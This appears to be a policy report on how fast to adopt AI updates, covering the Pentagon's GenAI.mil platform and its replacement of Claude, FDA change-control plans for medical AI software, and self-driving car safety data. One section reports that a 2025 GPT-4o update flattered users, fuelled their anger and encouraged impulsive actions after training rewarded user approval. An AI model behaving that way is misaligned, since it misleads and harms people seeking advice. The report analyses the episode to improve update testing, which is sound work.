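GenAI.mil, the department's main AI service for unclassified work, opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Michael said AI users rose from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million on the platform by June. More than 1.7 million people had used it by the end of August. Part of this growth came from orders, since the Navy told its organisations to move to the platform by April 30.

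GenAI.mil added new suppliers much more slowly than new users. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on February 9, but staff couldn't use ChatGPT there until August 31, 203 days later. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest standard for storing sensitive but unclassified information.

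When the service launched, it was still offering staff "the prior version 5.4 Terra", a source told DefenseScoop, although GPT-5.6 had been generally available for 53 days. The department had therefore missed its 30-day target on the first day. Three days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Future updates should be faster now that the secure environment exists.

Adopting new models is even harder on classified systems. In July the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was still describing GenAI.mil's move to higher classification levels as a plan (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Officials don't intend to use the platform's models for combat and are developing separate systems for that.

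### Replacing Claude

The best evidence on replacing a model in classified work comes from the department's dispute with Anthropic. In his January memorandum, Hegseth also demanded that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. So on February 27, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude.

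At the time, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems. Staff used Claude to analyse intelligence and write software. Palantir, a defence technology company, had also built it into the Maven Smart System, which organises intelligence and helps identify targets. Some of Maven's instructions and workflows were built with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so removing the model also meant changing the software around it. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," Michael said, as quoted in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

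| Date in 2026 | What had happened | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | The department's chief information officer gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | 7 |
| June 8 | Officials were still testing replacements for classified systems | 101 |
| September 10 | Michael said about 90% of classified AI work had moved | 195 |
| October 5 | The department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

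The March order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no workable alternative. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the candidates to replace Claude came from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

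Officials and users disagree about how quickly the change happened. Michael said in September that Palantir's Maven work had moved months earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. They also described Claude as part of Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Michael had a reason to exaggerate progress, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

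The effect on the work is just as uncertain. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said replacing Claude had no operational impact, but he was defending his own company's product (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). In March, an official had told Military Times that staff were already doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Excel. A contractor complained that operators had only just become comfortable with AI, and that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question.

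The department still finished much sooner than Saunders' 12 to 18 months. Political pressure may have sped up certification, or officials may have skipped parts of it. The department might have finished even sooner if some users hadn't delayed, hoping the two sides would settle.

Anthropic challenged the department's decision to label it a supply chain risk and won one case in August. On September 25, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The judges gave weight to Anthropic's having trained the model and its theoretical ability to update it, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

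The court's reasoning creates a problem for Hegseth's update policy, because any supplier that meets his deadline must be able to send new versions regularly, and that is one of the abilities that counted against Anthropic. The department needs to check those updates whoever sends them. It has also given up access to one of the leading developers, a serious loss if being months behind is as dangerous as Hegseth believes.

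### How much progress the department can capture

These delays give a rough estimate of the department's upgrade capture, the share of later progress it receives. If models improve steadily and each update arrives L days late, a system captures 1 − L/365 of the progress made in its first year.

| Delay | Upgrade capture after one year |
|---|---|
| 30 days, Hegseth's target | 0.92 |
| 203 days, from announcing ChatGPT to opening it | 0.44 |
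| 220 days, to remove Claude | 0.40 |
| 12 months or more, Saunders' estimate | 0 |

The hospital in the earlier example needed upgrade capture above about 0.49. An adopter like it should buy now if it can meet Hegseth's target, but wait if updates take seven months. The middle two rows probably understate what the department can achieve, because both involve a new supplier, and a new version from the same supplier should be easier to install. But the calculation leaves out the cost of testing, retraining and rewriting software for each update. If those costs are large, true upgrade capture is lower.

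An organisation can raise it by not depending on one model. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because no part of its work relied on a single supplier. The principle is sound, although the prediction came from a company eager to please its main customer. Hegseth similarly wanted systems whose parts another company could replace without the main contractor's help.

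Making models replaceable isn't enough if staff have built their work around one of them. When GenAI.mil opened, a defence official told DefenseScoop that it looked like a set of separate commercial products "that you lock yourself into". The department has since added ChatGPT and Grok, partly to avoid such lock-in. But ChatGPT lets staff build custom assistants, which may not work with another supplier's model. Before signing its next contract, the department could ask a few units to do a week's work with a competitor's model and see how much they had to rebuild.

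## Medical software and the problem of updates after approval

The Pentagon worried about getting new versions too slowly, whereas medical regulators worry that a new version will reach patients before anyone has checked it. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical software, it relies on evidence about one version. But much of the software's value comes from later changes, as the manufacturer gathers more data, corrects mistakes and makes it work with new scanners. Requiring a new application for every important change would leave hospitals using software that its manufacturer already knows how to improve, but if no changes needed one, the approved version would soon fall out of use and hospitals would be relying on versions the FDA had not reviewed.

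### Computer-aided mammography

The FDA first approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, or breast X-rays, in 1998. The software marks suspicious spots and a radiologist decides whether they matter. By 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, was paying for it, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

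By then there was evidence that the software didn't help. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine of about 429,000 mammograms taken at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities had started using the software during those years, so the researchers could compare results before and after. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger study in JAMA Internal Medicine, covering about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had read about 496,000 of these with the software.

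| | Fenton, before | Fenton, after | Lehman, without | Lehman, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The rise in sensitivity in Fenton's study could easily have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity was not. For every 1,000 women without cancer, clinics called back about 30 more for further tests, and the rate of biopsies rose by almost 20%. Lehman's study also found no benefit, and radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software had lower sensitivity when they used it.

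Neither study was a randomised trial, so differences between clinics or patients may have affected the results. Supporters could also object that Fenton had tested early software on radiologists who were new to it. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected such systems to become increasingly important if designers dealt with some neglected problems. The objection to Fenton's study applies to any software that keeps changing, because a large study always describes a version several years old. Lehman's study largely answered that objection, but only 17 years after the FDA's approval.

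Waiting for better evidence in 1998 would have done patients little harm, since the software turned out not to help. Clinics could have switched it off at any time, but Medicare's payments gave them a reason to keep it on. Medicare could instead have at first paid only clinics that took part in a comparison, which would probably have shown years earlier whether the software helped.

### The Swedish trial and the version it tested

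Newer systems learn to detect cancer from large collections of images. The best evidence for them comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public screening programme that randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, one radiologist read the rest, and all of them had the software's findings.

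The researchers planned three analyses. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first, which covered 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The second analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, while the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

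Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have harmed the patient. The latest report therefore looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a clear mammogram. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the AI group had 12% fewer of them. This difference could be chance, but the researchers had designed the trial to show only that AI was no worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is much stronger evidence than there was for the older software, though it does not show that fewer women died. The saving in work also depends on a system in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and American clinics normally use one.

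MASAI tested version 1.7 of the program Transpara, and hospitals can now buy version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two versions on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers whose mammograms only one radiologist would read falls from 12.9% to 6.5%. But version 2.1 was no better with interval cancers, and gave the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7.

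A comparison like this is much quicker than another trial and is a reasonable way to check whether a trial's results still apply after an update. But it measures only the software, and the older systems had already shown that radiologists may do no better with software than without it.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's answer to the update problem is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer asks permission for future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The agency proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress put it into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write one, and the FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025. The process has five steps:

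1. The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes. They might improve accuracy by retraining the model on new data, make it work with more scanners, or adapt it to a group of patients the device already covers. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether they will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. For each change, it describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals.
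3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will control the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the two sides can't agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorise the device.
5. After authorisation, the manufacturer can make a listed change without asking again, provided it follows the plan and the new version passes. It must record what it did and tell users about changes that affect them.

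A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change listed in the plan will probably need one too if the manufacturer doesn't test it as promised. A manufacturer can't use a plan to give a device a new intended use.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, so suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the new version's detection rate is at least 88%.

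If the new version detects 90% of emergencies in the test, the manufacturer needs about 860 emergencies to show that the detection rate is above the limit. If it detects 89%, the manufacturer needs about 3,800, because the result is closer to the limit. Once the manufacturer has also shown a significant fall in false alarms, it can install the update without a new application.

Suppose the manufacturer discovers that the retrained model can also predict an emergency before it begins. This ability may be more valuable than the planned improvement, but the manufacturer needs a new application to market the device for prediction. The plan contains no test of predictions, and a doctor who believes a wrong prediction may treat a patient who was never in danger.

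The comparison in this example is always with the original device. If the manufacturer could instead lose 2 points relative to the previous version each time, five updates could reduce detection from 90% to 80% without any of them failing. Other examples in the guidance show where the FDA draws the line:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
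| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs, even if it is just as accurate |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the manufacturer judges the results against a different standard from the one it promised |

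Manufacturers have begun using these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and its developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training.

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, or about 17%. The FDA issued its final guidance only that December, so the share may have grown since. But older devices had less opportunity to include a plan, so most of the 1,357 cleared devices counted by *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* probably don't have one. Without a plan, a manufacturer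 must submit a new application for each significant change or leave the device as it is.

### Recalls in the first year

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to test the device on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 cleared devices, 60 of which had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

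Lee and colleagues also estimated how many devices remained free of recalls after one, three and five years. The risk was clearly highest at the beginning:

| Time since clearance | Devices recalled for the first time | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 1.7% | 0.9% |

A hospital that waited a year before adopting a new device would avoid about two fifths of the first recalls that occur within five years. This works only if other hospitals don't wait, because many faults are discovered through use. If everyone waited, the same faults would probably appear a year later.

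A second study puts the typical recall slightly later. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The two studies aren't independent because both started from the FDA's list of AI devices. They also count different things, since Lee and colleagues' 43% includes repeated recalls of the same device.

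Both studies suggest that testing on patients before release would help. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. But they had recalled only 2.1% of the software-only devices, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software with equipment, so many of the recalls may have had little to do with an AI model. Lee and colleagues left out software fixes that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so the real number of early faults could be higher.

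Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer provides data confirming that the device works. This seems better than making every device wait for a long trial, because patients could use a promising device while the manufacturer gathered evidence. An expiring clearance for mammography software in 1998 could have forced its manufacturer to show within a few years whether it worked. The FDA would have to decide how far data on the first version could support a later one, and a change plan would help with that.

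### A ChatGPT update that needed no approval

ChatGPT isn't regulated as a medical device, although many people ask it for advice about their health and personal lives. No regulator had to approve the update to its GPT-4o model that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

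OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery under control.

The update then passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small number of users also liked it in a trial, but the trial was badly suited to finding this fault because people often like being flattered. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable test and trial results instead.

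OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release. It said it would act on testers' doubts even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The changes are sensible, but OpenAI still decides whether an update is ready.

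A predetermined change control plan might not have stopped this update. If the plan had contained the same tests, the new version would have passed them, because a plan can only test for faults that somebody has thought of. But it would have helped by requiring OpenAI to describe the new reward signal in advance and assess its risks, and a reviewer might have asked what happens when a model learns from users' approval. The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will monitor an update and whether they can return to the previous version.

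OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, finishing within about five days of starting the rollout. In Lee and colleagues' study, 59% of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of them had been open for more than three years. The comparison is a little unfair to manufacturers, because some recalls involved equipment that somebody had to repair. Medical software still needs more checking before an update, because a doctor may act on bad advice before the manufacturer withdraws the update.

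### Medical products built on language models

A medical product built on a large language model combines both problems. It can answer the same question differently each time, and it often depends on another company's model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reported in April that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images. But such products are getting closer to authorisation. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. Both have a designation meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't allow their makers to sell them.

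On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate these products. It suggests judging a product's risk by how serious a wrong answer would be and how independently the product acts. It also suggests testing products somewhat as medical schools test doctors. Examiners can't test a doctor on every possible case, so they assess the doctor's knowledge and reasoning and then watch the doctor treat patients. A product would take standard tests, called benchmarks, and then have its performance confirmed in a clinical setting.

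Updates are harder to deal with when another company designs them, because the manufacturer can't list the changes in advance and may not know they are coming. It could keep using one fixed version of the underlying model, but it would then gain little from upgrades, and the supplier might eventually stop offering that version. A manufacturer that instead adopted each new OpenAI model would have had to check three between July and November 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

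One idea in the FDA's paper is to rerun the benchmarks whenever a device changes. This would be quick, but the GPT-4o update shows that a model can pass familiar tests and still have a serious new fault. Manufacturers may also use another AI model to grade thousands of written answers, since having doctors grade them would be slow and expensive. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that AI graders from different model families can make the same errors. It proposes that manufacturers who use an AI grader to choose an update also document an independent clinical evaluation.

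A good way to test an update would be to run the new version silently alongside the old one. Doctors would still see only the old version's answers, while reviewers compared the two on the same patients. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists silent operation among the possible ways to confirm a product's performance, along with tests on past patient records and full clinical studies. Silent operation would take longer than a benchmark, but it could reveal a fault nobody had written a test for, without exposing patients to it.

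None of this is policy yet. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two measures of risk but warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

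The Chamber represents companies that would sell these tools, but its concern is reasonable, especially for places with few specialists. The FDA could limit the delay by asking for less evidence when a doctor checks every answer, but it shouldn't assume that the doctor will catch the mistakes. The radiologists in Lehman's study made the final decision on every mammogram, and those who read mammograms both with and without the software missed more cancers when they used it. The FDA should therefore test how well doctors perform with the product, and repeat the test when an update changes what they see.

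## Self-driving cars: release when better than people, or when nearly perfect?

Regulators can compare a driverless car with the human driver it replaces because the police have recorded people's crashes for decades. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND asked how safe driverless cars should be, compared with human drivers, before the public can buy them. Their study compared policies that allowed the cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average American driver.

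Kalra and Groves modeled 500 scenarios and found that the 10% policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly every scenario in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

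RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years, because buyers trust them sooner. By 2070 the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. The late cars are only about five years behind in safety, so most of the difference comes from the early cars' 20-year head start in replacing human drivers.

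The model's users choose its inputs, including how fast the cars spread and improve, how much people travel, and whether owners can upgrade old cars (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). "All scenarios" therefore means all the scenarios the researchers tried. They also assumed that cars improve mainly through use, since more miles on more kinds of road give the software more to learn from. Waiting did about as well as releasing early only when cars improved quickly without being widely used, which the researchers thought implausible.

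RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse had worked on Google's driverless car project and was co-founder and president of a robotics start-up developing autonomous vehicles, but says he had no influence on the study.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, or 200,000 over five years. The number of lives driverless cars would save in that time is 200,000 multiplied by their share of miles driven and by the fraction by which they reduce deaths per mile.

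| Years | Early release: share of miles | How much safer | Lives saved | Late release: share of miles | How much safer | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5% | 10% | 1,000 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 6–10 | 10% | 50% | 10,000 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 11–15 | 20% | 90% | 36,000 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 16–20 | 40% | 90% | 72,000 | 10% | 90% | 18,000 |
| 21–25 | 60% | 90% | 108,000 | 30% | 90% | 54,000 |
| 26–30 | 80% | 90% | 144,000 | 50% | 90% | 90,000 |
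| Total | | | 371,000 | | | 162,000 |

Early release saves 47,000 more lives than late release over 15 years and 209,000 more over 30, even though cars released later spread faster once they arrive. Hardly any of this gain comes from the first five years, when the cars are only slightly better than people. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the early release | Lives saved in 30 years |
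|---|---|
| None | 371,000 |
| Cars are 10% more dangerous than people for the first five years | 369,000 |
| Nobody can upgrade a car after buying it | 319,000 |
| Cars never get more than 10% safer | 43,000 |
| A public backlash bans the cars after year 5 | 1,000 |

The second row is a problem for anyone who uses the study to defend a "better than human" threshold. If early use makes cars safer later, the calculations also favour releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. The threshold therefore needs a different justification, such as the view that a company may not put strangers in more danger today to save other people later.

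The bottom two rows show that the argument can fail if the cars stop improving after release or the public stops tolerating them. Keeping the public's tolerance is harder than the total suggests, because in the first five years the early cars save 1,000 lives but are involved in 9,000 deaths, which newspapers would report.

### What went wrong at Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo were the two companies running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On August 10, California's utilities commission let both charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, although the fire department had complained about driverless cars obstructing its crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

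On October 2 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as an impact on the car's side and failed to detect that she was trapped underneath. The car pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

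Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to correct this technical fault with a software update. The company was also at fault for what its staff told reporters and officials, which included the first impact but left out the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging at the end. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

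A few more months of testing might not have revealed the technical fault, because only a rare chain of events exposed it. A smaller fleet would have been less likely to encounter such events, and the collision with the fire engine was a good reason to grow more slowly. But if Cruise had described the whole crash on October 3, it might have had its permits back within months. General Motors attributed its decision to the cost of the business and growing competition, so Cruise might have closed anyway.

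Outsiders could not have determined whether Cruise's cars drove better than people. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reviewed federal crash reports and judged 50 crashes involving Cruise serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. The IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate because it had no mileage data for Cruise. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the distance their cars drive. A regulator can't enforce a "better than human" threshold without both crash and mileage data.

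### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo, a sister company of Google, began driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020 and announced its first million miles without a human driver in early 2023. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in those miles of the kind people report to the police. By June 2026, Waymo's published total was 271.3 million miles.

Waymo enters each city in steps. In Denver, it started in September 2025 with employees driving the cars to map the streets. By August 2026 the cars were driving with no one inside, and Waymo planned to start carrying passengers by the end of the year, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company now operates in 15 American cities.

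Waymo and IIHS have each compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars, per million miles, with those of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS published its comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Calculated by | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, about 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
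| Waymo, 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, same miles | An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, same miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

In the bottom row, Waymo's cars had about three crashes, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% lower, so the gain extends beyond passengers. Waymo's cars are clearly past RAND's 10% threshold. Whether they are "nearly perfect" depends on the measure, because a 95% reduction would pass the strictest threshold, while a 68% reduction would fail even the 75% one.

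Waymo's figures depend on how it estimates the human crash rate. Many people never report an injury crash, so the company raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. It also adjusts the human rate because its cars drive more in busy districts, where people crash more often. These corrections are reasonable, and Waymo publishes the data behind them, but the method can matter a lot. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the lower figure.

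IIHS's comparison has limits too. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was slightly higher than people's.

Jacobs also questions the baseline, because the average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. The law already forbids some of that driving, so the average seems a low standard for a machine. But it is the right comparison for deciding whether the roads become safer, provided the taxi replaces an average driver. If the taxi replaces a sober professional, the benefit is smaller. Waymo says nobody has public data good enough for a comparison with sober professionals.

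### Deaths are too rare to settle it

Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022 and 42,514 people died in crashes, or one death for every 75 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 225 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than average. Waymo's cars have driven further than that, but they had been involved in three fatal collisions by August 2026, according to Westword. Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them, and in two a human driver had run into the back of an empty Waymo. The company accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles to make a claim about deaths alone.

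Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that proving a car's reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, far more than test fleets could drive before release. The lower of RAND's thresholds is also the harder one to check, because it would take about 20 billion miles to distinguish a car that is 10% safer than people from chance, but only roughly 400 million for one that is 90% safer. If regulators insisted on proof from deaths, they would wait longer under the 10% rule than under the 90% rule. In practice they have to use injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to count, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

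### Improvement without mass use

In Kalra and Groves's early scenario, consumers bought driverless cars in 2020. Instead, companies kept the cars and ran them as taxis. All of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 total less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. The cars nevertheless became much safer than human drivers, which contradicts the study's view that such improvement was implausible without widespread use. A small fleet on varied streets, together with simulation, was apparently enough. Limited release was a third option besides selling imperfect cars to everyone and keeping them in the laboratory, and it provided much of the learning at little risk.

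But it captured few of the benefits. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about one serious crash every five million miles and have prevented 55 so far. RAND's point about the head start still applies, because a fleet that stays this small can't save many lives, however safe its cars are.

Events in 2026 also show that more driving doesn't automatically fix a fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses whose red lights were flashing. The recall was a software update, which posed the same problem as updates to medical software. On November 9, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety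 violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

Its trouble on freeways followed a similar course:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo began driverless freeway trips in California |
| May 2026 | It paused freeway trips after cars drove into construction zones |
| June | It recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the fault |
| July | It resumed freeway trips |
| November 5 | Three cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 |
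| November 6 | A car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 |
| November 11 | The DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo filed two more recalls |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. One of the recalls concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo announced it while still working on the repair. The other, which followed a collision, concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that together they cover all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. NHTSA and the country's accident investigators are also looking into a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

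Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, but Waymo's low crash rates are little evidence that its taxis are safe there. The rates cover only surface streets, because the company had too few freeway miles to publish a freeway rate. The DMV was therefore right to treat freeways as a separate release. Its ban protects road workers, leaves the taxis running on city streets and lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that Waymo will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, so it can go on learning.

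### Can one crash set back the whole technology?

RAND's main estimates leave out the chance of a public backlash. Kalra acknowledged that anger over a single crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and lead to more deaths than anything else. She concluded that the cars should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly safer than the average driver and nearly perfect.

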